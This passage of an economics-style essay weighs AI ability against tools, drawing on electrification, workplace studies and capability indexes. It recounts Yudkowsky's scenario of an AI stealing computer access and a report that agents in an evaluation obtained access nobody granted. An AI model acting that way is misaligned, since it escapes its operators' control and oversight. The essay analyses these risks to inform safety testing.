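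His own example of a tool that needs few outsiders was a factory that builds things atom by atom, including copies of itself. He guessed that the owner of a modern computer sent back to 1950 could not use it to take over the world, because nobody there could make the chips. A factory that made its own parts would remove that obstacle. But he pointed out that self-replication comes in degrees. A machine may make 99 percent of itself and still need one expensive chip from somebody else, and by the time it needs nothing from outsiders, rivals may have machines nearly as good.

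### The restatement of 2013

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky framed the same question more carefully as one about the returns on investing intelligence in making more intelligence. He described three broad possibilities. If k is below 1, each improvement makes the next one harder to reach and progress fizzles out. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy, and each system contributes only a small part. He thought this was roughly Hanson's position, though Hanson had not confirmed it. If k is well above 1, one system may rapidly pull away from everyone else.

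The third case depends on an AI getting tools quickly. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the system first rewrites its own software and buys or steals access to far more computers, which it can do without building chip factories. It needs new physical technology only after these gains run out, and by then it is much better at inventing it. He compared a limit on the AI's growth to a rod that absorbs neutrons in a pile of uranium. Uranium does nothing to remove the rod, but economists expect a rational agent to look for a way around whatever limits it.

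The first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, shows why delay matters as much as k. The pile's k was 1.0006, and its output doubled only every two minutes because it relied on a small fraction of neutrons that come out late. With the same k from the immediate neutrons alone, output would have doubled every tenth of a second, more than a thousand times as fast. Delay must matter as much for tools. A factory owner whose profits pay for a better factory every 20 years and a programmer who improves her software every afternoon could have the same k but very different growth rates.

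Yudkowsky compared China with Australia to explain why returns on knowledge need not favour the leader. China's economy was growing at about 8 percent a year and Australia's at about 3, because China could easily import knowledge that others had already produced. Early humans, by contrast, kept moving further ahead of chimpanzees, who could not copy human genes. If AI projects can readily use each other's improvements, those that are behind should be able to catch up, as China was doing. If the leading project keeps its methods secret, or uses software that other projects' systems can't run, it should keep moving further ahead, as early humans did.

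He leaned towards expecting a single leader, mostly because he thought the returns would be large enough to outweigh everything else. But he called the size of the returns an open problem and asked for models that could be proved wrong by historical evidence. We cannot measure k for an AI from the history of factories and offices, but that history does provide evidence about the delay.

### Factories built for steam

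New York and London had electric generating stations by 1881, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical drive in American factories. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* takes the 1900 figure from the economic historian Paul David. In his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David asked why such a useful tool took so long to raise productivity. Economists were then puzzled that computers seemed to be in use everywhere but had little visible effect on productivity figures, and David thought the slow effect of the electric motor might help explain why.

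A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned long shafts and belts that drove every machine. According to HNN, a history website, the belts all ran at the same speed, and owners built the factory on several floors around the engine. When electricity arrived, many owners simply attached a few motors to the old shafts. They saved some energy but kept the same building and layout, and often the old steam engine. The idle engine still counted as capital, and measured productivity could even fall.

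The large savings came from giving each machine its own motor. A factory with no overhead shafts did not need heavy walls or several floors. Its owner could arrange machines in the order the work required, and could stop one for repairs without stopping the others. But this required a new building, and it made no sense to demolish an old one that was still profitable. The best electric factories therefore appeared first in growing industries, such as tobacco and transport equipment, which needed new buildings anyway.

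Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, traced the electrification of manufacturing from 1880 to 1930. Electricity reduced the energy needed to drive machinery, but more importantly it let manufacturers get more output from the same capital and labour. The big rise in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations. David found that productivity also improved more in industries that installed more electric motors in that decade. He calculated that the motors could account statistically for about half of the acceleration, which leaves room for other causes. David and Wright, in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, reject a purely technological explanation of the surge and compare American electrification with Britain's to show how much surrounding conditions mattered.

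This history partly supports the view that ability acquires the tools it needs. Owners rebuilt their factories without being ordered to once it was profitable. But an owner in 1900 who understood electric motors perfectly would still have had a factory full of shafts, and that knowledge would not have made the old building wear out any faster. A new firm could start with a better building, which is one reason the delay for an industry is a poor guide to the delay for its fastest firm.

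### Computers and reorganization

In offices, too, computers seem to have raised output most where managers changed how people worked. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, studied large American firms between 1987 and 1994, looking at computers, new products and a style of organization that gave teams and individual workers more say in decisions. Firms that had more of one tended to have more of the others. Computers and reorganization were also complements, meaning that computers added more to output where the organization had changed as well.

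A well-managed firm might buy computers and reorganize, yet do well for reasons that have little to do with either. *Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) reduced this problem. It found that American multinationals operating in Europe got more from information technology than other multinationals there. The productivity of a European workplace's technology rose when an American multinational took it over, but not when a multinational from another country did. Most of the American advantage came from how the firms managed people, including promotion, rewards and the handling of poor performance.

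The takeovers are the most useful evidence, because the workplace stayed in the same country and industry while its management changed. They also suggest that a workplace can gain the missing complement within a few years if an owner brings it from elsewhere instead of having to develop it. Buyers may still have chosen workplaces that were about to improve, though it is less clear why only American buyers would have been good at choosing them.

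Not every study finds the pattern. *Organizational Redesign, Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity* reports little evidence that computer use and reorganization raise productivity together, either in a nationally representative sample or within industries. It notes that its data may capture only short-run effects. That is a reasonable defence, but explanations based on delay are hard to test because almost any disappointing result can be read as a sign that the benefits have not arrived yet.

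*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) makes the explanation more exact. Firms spend heavily on things that don't appear in the accounts as capital, such as retraining staff and redesigning procedures. If a firm of 100 people moves 10 of them from ordinary production to planning how to use a new system, its measured output per worker falls by about 10 percent, even though the 10 are making something valuable. When the new procedures start to raise output, measured productivity looks too high, because statisticians see the extra output but not the earlier investment behind it. After correcting for such investments around computer hardware and software, the paper estimates that the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent above the official measure.

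This kind of J-curve is partly a measurement error, since the firm was never as unproductive as it seemed. But factories that adopted AI may have suffered a real loss. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau data on American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. It found that adopting AI was associated with a fall in productivity of 1.33 percentage points. Firms that expected to gain most were more likely to adopt AI, and correcting for this raised the estimated short-run loss to about 60 percentage points. The two estimates are so far apart that we can be more confident in the direction of the effect than in its size.

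The losses fell mainly on older businesses. About a third of the loss at older plants came from giving up structured management practices, such as tracking performance against targets, that had made their other tools useful. Among firms that survived, those that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than those without it. That comparison leaves out the firms that failed, so it overstates what a typical adopter could expect. The study also ends before factories could use AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.

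### AI systems that make their own tools

In all of these cases people had to do the rebuilding, and owners waited for buildings to wear out while managers took years to learn a new way of working. A defender of the view can reply that an AI system may not need to wait for either. Much of its workplace, including its scaffold, is software, and writing software is one of the things such systems do best. A system that needs a program for comparing test results can often write one in minutes and use it at once. In the terms of the Chicago pile, this would shorten the delay even if k stayed the same.

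This matters most in AI research, where a system's work can improve the next system. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of human labour. Staff said the agents were especially good at fixing problems with the software that runs experiments. Several teams had held office hours to help researchers with such problems, but attendance fell and one team stopped holding them. This is a small example of AI maintaining the tools of AI research.

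A follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimated how often agents, without human help, finished the tasks researchers gave them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
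| Four to eight hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |

Over seven months, the rate doubled for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones. The rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they do not mean that agents were doing 46 percent of the research. OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over. If they had learned to avoid tasks that agents fail, the rate would rise even if the agents had not improved. More ambitious choices would instead mean that the agents improved more than the table shows.

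Agents' success varied a lot by type of work. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded without help 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time when writing code for running finished models. This unevenness matters if Kremer's production function applies to research. OpenAI's September post describes research in much the same way, as a series of steps in which a failure at any one can hold up the rest. OpenAI expected the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. High-level planning was still a very small part of what agents did.

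OpenAI named computing power as another limit, one that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. In an afternoon, an agent can write a better program for managing experiments, but it can't make chips by writing software. The number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot since 2025. Because the agents improved over the same period, the record doesn't show how much either contributed.

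A survey question in the November report comes closer to separating them. The median researcher would have given up 30 percent of the team's computing power, or 40 percent of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. Cunningham and colleagues had proposed asking managers a similar question. The answers suggest that researchers consider the agents very valuable but not a replacement for everything else. However, the researchers were guessing about a situation none of them had faced, and their willingness to give up some computing power or staff is little evidence of what would happen if a laboratory had far more agents and the same number of chips.

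Outside tests also point to fast progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing quickly and getting harder to measure. This difficulty is awkward for the view in this section, because if ability decides which tools a system will have, then ability is the main thing to measure.

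On the available evidence, AI has shortened the delay most for software tools. For a physical tool, the system still has to find someone who owns one or wait for somebody to build it. This is less of an obstacle because a great deal of equipment already exists and is connected to the internet. Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario relied on this, with the AI taking over existing computers before it built anything. We therefore can't infer how long a system will go without more chips from the time needed to build a chip factory.

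### Tools given and tools taken

An able system can end up with more tools because people give them to it or because it gets them by itself. Growth theory does not distinguish between the two, since in the formula capital catches up with A whether investors offer the firm money or the firm seeks a loan. For AI safety, however, the two need different responses. If operators connect more able systems to more tools because it is profitable, they can choose to stop, and a law or company rule could make them. If the system obtains access against its operators' wishes, a rule about what operators may grant will not be enough.

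Operators granted most of the access that AI systems have today. OpenAI's researchers, for example, chose to give agents more work and more computing power as the agents improved. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had obtained access that nobody had granted them. If a system can do this, the tools listed at the start of a test are only the minimum it could use.

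People also look for substitutes when someone restricts a tool, as OpenAI's researchers did that summer. On August 7, OpenAI moved work on its Astra model into more secure research environments because of evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 percent. Researchers moved much of it to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the fall, so the total amount of training was almost unchanged.

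The strong version of the view, that a capable system always gets the tools it needs eventually, is hard to refute, because a system without them may not have had enough time. A developer needs a more limited claim about how long this takes. Keeping a system's tools at 1 for six months is useful if the developer needs six months to test it, even if the system could raise them to 4 within two years. Restricting the tools is of little use if the system could raise them in a weekend. The delay depends on what the system can already do, which tools it lacks, and how well people guard them, so an estimate for one system and one set of safeguards will not apply to a better system.

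## When two inputs can be reduced to one number

A tester who examines an AI system before it acquires more tools has to decide whether to record one figure for the system as it stands or separate figures for its ability and its tools. One figure is enough for a single task, because output on that task ranks every pairing of ability and tools, whatever the elasticity of substitution. The carpenter with the hand saw and the apprentice with the table saw cut the same number of boards, and a customer who only wants boards has no reason to prefer either.

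Using one number becomes difficult when it has to cover several tasks, or one task under different conditions. In *Introduction to a Theory of the Internal Structure of Functional Relationships*, Leontief (1947) studied when an index can stand in for a group of inputs. Economists now call this idea separability. Masazo Sono had introduced it independently in 1945, according to *Separability* (Frondel and Schmidt, 2008).

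Let output depend on ability A, tools K and some third input L. An index J can stand in for the first two if

F(A, K, L) = G(J(A, K), L)

so that anyone who knows J and L can work out the output without knowing A and K. If the functions are smooth and more of each input raises output, such an index exists exactly when the ratio

(∂F/∂A) ÷ (∂F/∂K)

does not depend on L. The ratio is the rate at which extra tools make up for a small loss of ability.

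Suppose L is the quality of the drawings that a workshop gives its carpenters. If output is L × (A + K), one unit of tools always makes up for one unit of ability, and the index is A + K. But if better drawings make ability more productive and don't affect tools, output might be LA + K, and a unit of ability is then worth L units of tools. With good drawings (L = 2), a worker with an ability of 4 and tools of 1 produces 9, while one with an ability of 1 and tools of 4 produces 6. With poor drawings (L = ½), the first worker produces 3 and the second produces 4.5. Which worker produces more depends on L, so no index of A and K alone can rank them correctly in both workshops.

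### From one task to many

With many tasks, the choice of task takes the place of L. A single index combining ability and tools works for every task only if tools replace ability at the same rate in each. Suppose output is A^0.8 × K^0.2 on one task and A^0.2 × K^0.8 on another. To produce the same output after losing 1 percent of their ability, a worker needs about 4 percent more tools on the first task and about 0.25 percent more on the second.

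| Ability (A) | Tools (K) | A^0.8 × K^0.2 | A^0.2 × K^0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 9.2 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 16 | 1.7 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The top row scores higher than the second on one task and lower on the other, so no single number can rank them correctly for both. Averaging each row's two scores gives about 5.5 for both rows, which makes them look equal when they differ on each task. If the first task counts three times as much as the second, the top row gets 7.3 and the second row 3.6, but that gap depends on the choice of weights.

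The bottom row is easy to rank because it has at least as much of both inputs as any other row. If ability and tools always rose together, any number that rose with them would rank every pair correctly.

Whether ability (A) and tools (K) are complements is a separate question from whether one number can describe them. If output on every task is the square root of AK, the inputs are complements and AK ranks every pair correctly. If output is 0.8A + 0.2K on one task and 0.2A + 0.8K on another, the inputs are not complements, and no single number ranks every pair correctly on both tasks. The top row (A = 16, K = 1) scores 13 and 4, while the second row (A = 1, K = 16) scores 4 and 13. An experiment showing that a model and its tools interact would not show that one number can describe them.

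### Whether tools form a quantity

Even K may not be a single number. A scaffold might include a browser, a command line and a store of notes. By Leontief's condition, these combine into one quantity of tools only if the rate at which one can replace another is the same for every model. That rate probably varies, because a command line is little use to a model that can't use command-line programs.

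Economists usually combine different machines by adding up what they are worth. In the 1950s and 1960s, Joan Robinson and others in Cambridge, England, argued with Paul Samuelson, Robert Solow and others in Cambridge, Massachusetts, about whether this makes sense. Robinson's side thought the standard theory was circular because it used the quantity of capital to explain the return on capital, but the value of a machine already depends on the interest rate.

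Samuelson conceded a point in 1966 with an example of two ways to make the same product. One uses 7 units of labour two periods before the sale. The other uses 2 units three periods before and 6 units one period before. The wage is 1 per unit of labour, and the producer pays interest on wages until the sale.

| Interest per period | Cost with one stage of labour | Cost with two stages |
|---|---|---|
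| 0 percent | 7 | 8 |
| 50 percent | 15.75 | 15.75 |
| 75 percent | 21.4 | 21.2 |
| 100 percent | 28 | 28 |
| 150 percent | 43.75 | 46.25 |

The one-stage method is cheaper at interest rates below 50 percent and again above 100 percent. If one method simply used more capital, producers would abandon it as the interest rate rose and never return to it. These rates are extreme, and many economists treated such cases as curiosities. But Zambelli (2017), in *The Aggregate Production Function is NOT Neoclassical*, calculated total output, capital and labour from detailed data and found that they did not behave as the standard theory expects.

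Franklin Fisher instead asked when the capital of many firms can be added up into one total that works in a production function. Kevin Bryan, in a passage quoted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read*, calls the conditions "ridiculously stringent". With constant returns to scale and labour that moves to wherever it produces most, capital can be added up only if the firms' production functions are identical, except that one firm's machine may count as, for example, two of another's. A bakery and a steelworks will not meet this condition. Different kinds of labour can be added up only if every firm hires them in the same proportions.

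*Aggregation in Production Functions* (Felipe and Fisher, 2003) surveys this theory and concludes that none of the usual reasons for continuing to use national production functions is valid. That counts against the national elasticities described earlier. The model of capital-skill complementarity did forecast wages fairly well, but good forecasts may not be enough to justify a national function. In simulations that Fisher published in 1971, a national function often predicted wages well in economies where he knew that no true one existed, as long as labour's share of income stayed fairly steady. *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions* offers an alternative, with formulas that calculate national elasticities from facts about individual producers.

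### What outputs and prices cannot reveal

Even if ability and tools can each be measured by a number, predicting what will happen when a system loses its tools still requires the elasticity of substitution. Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez proved in 1978 that the elasticity and the bias of technical change cannot both be determined from a record of one economy's output, inputs and prices. Each year's record gives one point on the production function and, through prices, the slope there. The elasticity depends on how the slope changes along the curve, but technical change may have moved the curve by the next year.

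For example, suppose ability, tools and output all equal 1 in the first year, and each input receives half of income. In the second year, ability is still 1, tools and output have risen to 4, and each input still receives half of income. A unit of tools therefore earns a quarter as much, relative to a unit of ability, as it did before. If progress made ability four times as effective, the constant-elasticity formula fits both years exactly with any elasticity.

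| Elasticity | Relative return on tools if only their number had changed | What progress did to that return | Output in year two if tools fall back to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | One sixteenth | Multiplied it by 4 | 1.6 |
| 1 | One quarter | Nothing | 2 |
| 2 | One half | Halved it | 2.25 |

Only the last column matters to a laboratory thinking of withdrawing a system's tools, but the record fits all three answers equally well. More years of data would not show which is right if progress could take a different form each year.

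Economists can infer more by assuming that progress follows a steady path, as Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman did in their simulations. They can also compare firms that use the same technology in the same year but face different prices, or run an experiment. AI researchers have an advantage over economists because they can freeze a model and change only its tools, whereas no one can stop progress in an economy to study the effect of scarcer machines.

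Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) faced a similar problem in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They wanted to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more training compute, the computation used to train a model, but the two had grown together. So they estimated the effect of compute alone by comparing models of different sizes within each generation of Meta's LLaMA family, which share a training recipe. They attributed the remaining progress to algorithms. Using the effect of compute estimated from the first generation, they found that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell 5-fold a year. The second generation gave 4-fold, and LLaMA 3.1 gave 20-fold. Their central estimate was 6-fold, but the spread shows how much it depends on the assumed effect of compute.

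### Tools priced in training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit for the benefits of tools, prompts and scaffolds. They measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, with and without the improvement, then estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to match the improved one. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, so a gain of 5 means that the improvement raises performance as much as five times the training compute would.

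They worked only from published results, often by finding a small improved model that beat a larger plain one. Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5, and adapting the model typically cost less than 1 percent of its original training. Some of their figures follow, for models that are now very old.

| Technique | Type of test | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (a calculator, search engine and other tools) | Mathematics, facts and dates | Over 20 |
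| Toolformer | General question answering | Over 7 |
| Toolformer | Translation | About 1 |
| WebGPT (a web browser) | Long answers to questions | About 13 |
| Step-by-step reasoning in the prompt | School mathematics | About 9 |
| LATS (a scaffold that searches over possible actions) | Programming | Over 10 |

The compute-equivalent gain is the rate in Leontief's condition, here the rate at which tools replace training. One number could cover both tools and training only if Toolformer's gain were the same on every task. The figures of over 20 and over 7 are lower bounds, so the true gains could be equal. But Toolformer had a translation system among its tools and showed no significant improvement in translation, which is hard to reconcile with a gain of over 20 elsewhere. The comparisons used models from different developers, so part of the difference may come from how each was trained.

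The benefit of some tools cannot be expressed as an amount of extra training compute. For example, researchers had connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment and used it to carry out chemical experiments. Davidson and colleagues did not estimate a gain for such cases, because a language model without tools cannot do the task however much compute is used to train it. People also worry about dangerous uses of chemistry, so the measure is unavailable in a field where safety testers may need it most.

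Later estimates also depend on the task. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) that training models to reason at length improved them as much as using about 10 times the compute would have, with a range from 1 to 100 times. The gain for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was four times as large on a mathematics competition as on a science exam. About a tenth of the benchmarks, or standard tests, showed essentially no improvement. Roughly half the gain in the Claude models came from thinking longer when answering, so the estimate combines a change in the model with a change in how much computing power people let it use.

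The gain can also depend on the model's size and on what it already has. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained small language models with and without various improvements. Replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 for an easy performance target and 29 for a harder one. Multiplying the gains from the separate improvements would give a total of 21.7, but together they gave only 7.9. These were improvements in training rather than tools, but nothing suggests that gains from tools multiply more reliably. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports an informal estimate by Anthropic that tools, prompts, scaffolds and similar techniques make models 3 times as efficient each year. The estimate may be useful for a rough forecast, but it averages over tasks where the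 true figure could be 1 or 20.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most published comparisons of general ability now rely on indexes that merge many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of the work by Ho and colleagues, predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α controls how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI estimates all these values together and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, which give scores for 264 models.

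The formula has no term for the scaffold, so the scaffold's effect shows up in the other terms. An excellent scaffold makes a test look easier if every model uses it, and makes a model look more capable if only that model uses it. Ho and colleagues used consistent set-ups for the tests Epoch AI ran itself, but the outside results they collected generally used different scaffolds for different models. When a model has several scores on a benchmark, for example with different amounts of thinking, Epoch AI keeps the highest. This is a reasonable way to find out the most a model can do, but it means that C, though called capability, partly reflects the set-up as well as the model.

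A scaffold's apparent value also depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML (α = 0.08) and ARC-AGI (α = 0.21). If a scaffold raised a model's score from 48 to 72 percent, the gain under the formula would be about 13 points of capability on WeirdML and 5 on ARC-AGI. The published index combines evidence from all of a model's benchmarks, so any one scaffold usually has a smaller effect.

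A single number nevertheless predicts scores well. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) looked for the smallest set of underlying abilities that could explain the results of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. The main test found only one. However, release date accounted for about half of the variation in that ability, so the benchmarks may agree partly because newer models are better at everything. When Zhu predicted each benchmark from the others, the most accurate methods did better with several abilities than with one, but another kind of method did better with one.

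The leaderboard Zhu used also ran every model with the same scaffold. His results are therefore evidence about whether different abilities can be reduced to one number, but not about whether ability and tools can be.

Test-takers whose abilities have not improved together are more informative. Most people score almost perfectly on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI but near chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. This is a real example of the reversed ranking in the two-task table. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, therefore estimates four abilities for each test-taker instead of one, and it predicts missing scores much better than a single index. Its formula lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. A version in which every ability was necessary failed to produce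 a stable estimate, but this is not good evidence that the abilities are substitutes. The typical test-taker had about six scores, so the failure may only reflect a shortage of data.

### Usefulness and danger

An index built from useful tasks ranks systems by danger only if harmful tasks trade ability against tools in the same way, or if systems with more ability also have better tools. Suppose most useful work resembles the first task in the table and an attack resembles the second. The index would rank the able system with poor tools first, although the other system would be more than five times as good at the attack. Some harmful tasks may depend mostly on ability, and the index would rank systems more accurately for those.

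According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the index favours benchmarks that are "diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated, and widely used". The *FAQ* also warns that a specialized model may score low despite being very capable in its field. Such a model could be a serious danger if its field were hacking. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* includes a cybersecurity index, which adds 34 benchmarks because the general index has almost none on the subject. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* used an earlier version of the cybersecurity index and found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead.

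The cybersecurity index is a better guide to danger than the general one, but its tests also fix what the model has access to. ExploitBench gives the model a description of a software flaw and leaves the usual defences on, while ExploitGym turns standard defences off. A model that an operator keeps offline gets the same score as an identical one with internet access, so anyone using the score needs a separate record of the access each operator allows.

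Real-world results include the effects of access, but they are hard to interpret. Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview to secure their software, and in May 2026 the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organizations was 262 percent above its 2025 level. The programme also offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the companies may have found more flaws because they searched more. Epoch AI concluded that the model was clearly better at exploiting known flaws but that its advantage in finding new ones was uncertain. Running an older model on the same software with the same budget would have helped to separate Mythos Preview's ability from the effect of the spending.

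## What workers carry with them to a new workplace

Economists who study pay can rarely run an experiment that changes only people's tools, but they can study people who change jobs. A carpenter who moves from a well-equipped workshop to a poorly equipped one keeps their skill but not the saws, so any change in their results is evidence about the workshop. If enough people move, a researcher can estimate a worker effect for each person and a workplace effect for each employer. The same method works for AI models that run in several scaffolds.

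### The two-way model

Average pay can't separate the two effects. A workshop with high average pay may pay everyone generously, or it may employ people who would earn a lot anywhere. Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis (1999), in *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms*, separated the effects with the equation

log of pay = worker effect + workplace effect + effect of experience and similar traits + chance

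Suppose Ben moves from a workshop called North to one called South, and his pay falls from $20 to $15 an hour. Ann earns $40 at North and has never worked anywhere else. The model implies that she would earn $30 at South. Effects that add in logarithms multiply in dollars, so South pays everyone three quarters of what North would pay them. Moving from South to North would raise Ann's pay by $10 an hour and Ben's by $5, so ability and workplace are complements. But the model rules out a workplace that raises one person's pay by a third and another's by a tenth. That would be an interaction, an effect specific to the pairing of worker and workplace.

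The other main assumption, which economists call exogenous mobility, is that workers' moves between employers don't depend on the chance part of their pay. Able workers can still be more likely to join high-paying employers. But if Ben left North after an unusually bad year, his pay would probably have recovered wherever he worked, and the model would attribute the recovery to South. The model also assumes that a former employer doesn't affect someone's later pay, for example through training.

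Finally, a researcher can compare employers only if workers' moves connect them. If nobody has moved between North and South, the researcher can still compare them through a third workshop that has exchanged workers with both. But if nobody ever joins or leaves a workshop, the researcher can't tell from the records whether its people are able or its pay is generous.

Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis studied more than a million French workers at more than 500,000 employers, and found that differences between people mattered more for pay than differences between employers. They traced about 90 percent of the pay gaps between industries to the people who worked in them. In the United States between 2007 and 2013, worker effects accounted for 59 percent of the variation in earnings and employer effects for 10 percent, according to *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* (Bonhomme, Lamadon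 and Manresa, 2026). Another 13 percent came from sorting, the tendency of highly paid people to work for high-paying employers.

Such figures are less reliable than the size of the samples suggests. The estimate for a small firm may rest on three or four people who joined or left. If one of them got a large raise on arrival by chance, the firm's estimated effect will be too high, which makes the estimated effects of its other staff too low. Errors like this exaggerate the differences between workplaces and make it look as if high-paying workplaces employ less able people. When researchers used only a tenth of the workers in a set of German records, the correlation between worker and workplace effects was low or negative, but with all the workers it was clearly positive.

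Bonhomme, Holzheu and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Should we Trust Estimates of Firm Effects and Worker Sorting?*, corrected for the problem in two ways, using data from Austria, Italy, Norway, Sweden and the United States. The column for earlier studies gives the middle half of those studies' estimates, and the other columns give the range across the five countries.

| Share of the variation in pay | Earlier studies | Random-effects correction | Fixed-effects correction |
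|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace effects | 15 to 25 percent | 5 to 13 percent | 6 to 16 percent |
| Sorting | −2 to 18 percent | 10 to 20 percent | 5 to 13 percent |

The shares describe only the differences that exist among employers, so workplaces can have a small share and still matter a lot to what people can do. If every carpenter in a country had an equally good table saw, saws would explain none of the variation in carpenters' pay, yet taking the saws away would more than halve their output. The workplace effect also reflects how much an employer chooses to pay, so a firm with strong unions or large profits can have a high workplace effect without having better tools.

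### Why pay may hide the match

Eeckhout and Kircher (2011), in *Identifying Sorting—In Theory*, doubt that pay can show how productive a pairing is. A firm that hires someone gives up the chance to hire someone else for the job, and the best firms give up the most. Suppose that output is the worker's quality multiplied by the firm's, and that workers normally join firms of equal quality and split the output evenly with them. The table shows what a worker of quality 4 could earn at each of three firms.

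| Firm's quality | Output with this worker | What the firm would keep with its usual worker | Left to pay this worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 24 | 18 | 6 |

The worker produces most at the firm of quality 6 but earns most at the firm of quality 4. A worker of quality 6 could earn 16 at the firm of quality 4 and 18 at the firm of quality 6. Moving to the better firm therefore lowers the first worker's pay and raises the second's, so no single workplace effect describes both moves.

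Pay also peaks at the right firm when the ablest people belong in the least productive firms. Eeckhout and Kircher give the example of consulting, where the worst-performing firms may need the best consultants. Pay alone therefore can't show whether able workers do most for good firms or for bad ones. It can show how much the match matters, because workers who lose a lot from a poor match will turn down more firms before accepting one.

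The additive model fits pay fairly well. Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa found it a reasonable approximation for Sweden, though they also found some interactions and influence from past employers. A good fit suggests that the peak in the table is not very sharp in real labour markets. But other researchers have found that the same employer can affect the pay of men and women differently, which is hard to explain by tools. Measuring what people produce would avoid these problems, but for most jobs nobody records each worker's output.

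### Surgeons who work at more than one hospital

Heart surgery is an exception. In a coronary bypass operation, a surgeon grafts on a blood vessel to carry blood around a blocked artery, and hospitals record whether the patient survives. Many American heart surgeons are independent and operate at several hospitals in the same month, so researchers can compare the same surgeon in two workplaces without waiting for a job change, by which time the surgeon might also have become more experienced.

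Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, studied more than 38,000 bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 Pennsylvania hospitals in 1994 and 1995 to see whether recent practice improved a surgeon's results everywhere or only at the hospital where it took place. Surgeons who had done about 18 more operations at a hospital in the previous quarter had a patient death rate there about 0.3 percentage points lower, compared with a typical predicted rate of 1.8 percent. Ten more operations at other hospitals were associated with a rate only about 0.01 points lower, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

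Some of what a surgeon gains from practice at one hospital, then, seems not to carry over to another. This might be familiarity with the nurses, anaesthetists and routines, and it might also be influence, if a surgeon who brings in a lot of business can insist on the best team. Huckman and Pisano controlled for a surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations, a rough measure of influence. Practice at the same hospital still helped, although the contrast with practice elsewhere became less certain. The published version of the study, *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006), calls the evidence for familiarity preliminary.

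Deaths are so rare that comparing one surgeon's death rates across hospitals is unreliable. One surgeon in the Pennsylvania data had a death rate of 0.7 percent at one hospital (1 death in 143 operations) and 6.8 percent at another (5 in 74). Surgeons also chose where they worked, and may have done more operations where things were already going well. In *Provider-hospital "fit" and patient outcomes*, Huesch (2011) looked for an effect of the particular pairing of surgeon and hospital in 12,983 bypass admissions in Massachusetts. The pairing had a small but meaningful effect on what happened during the operation and on which drugs patients took home. Differences among patients and hospitals accounted for nearly all the variation in deaths.

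### When a good hospital helps a weak surgeon most

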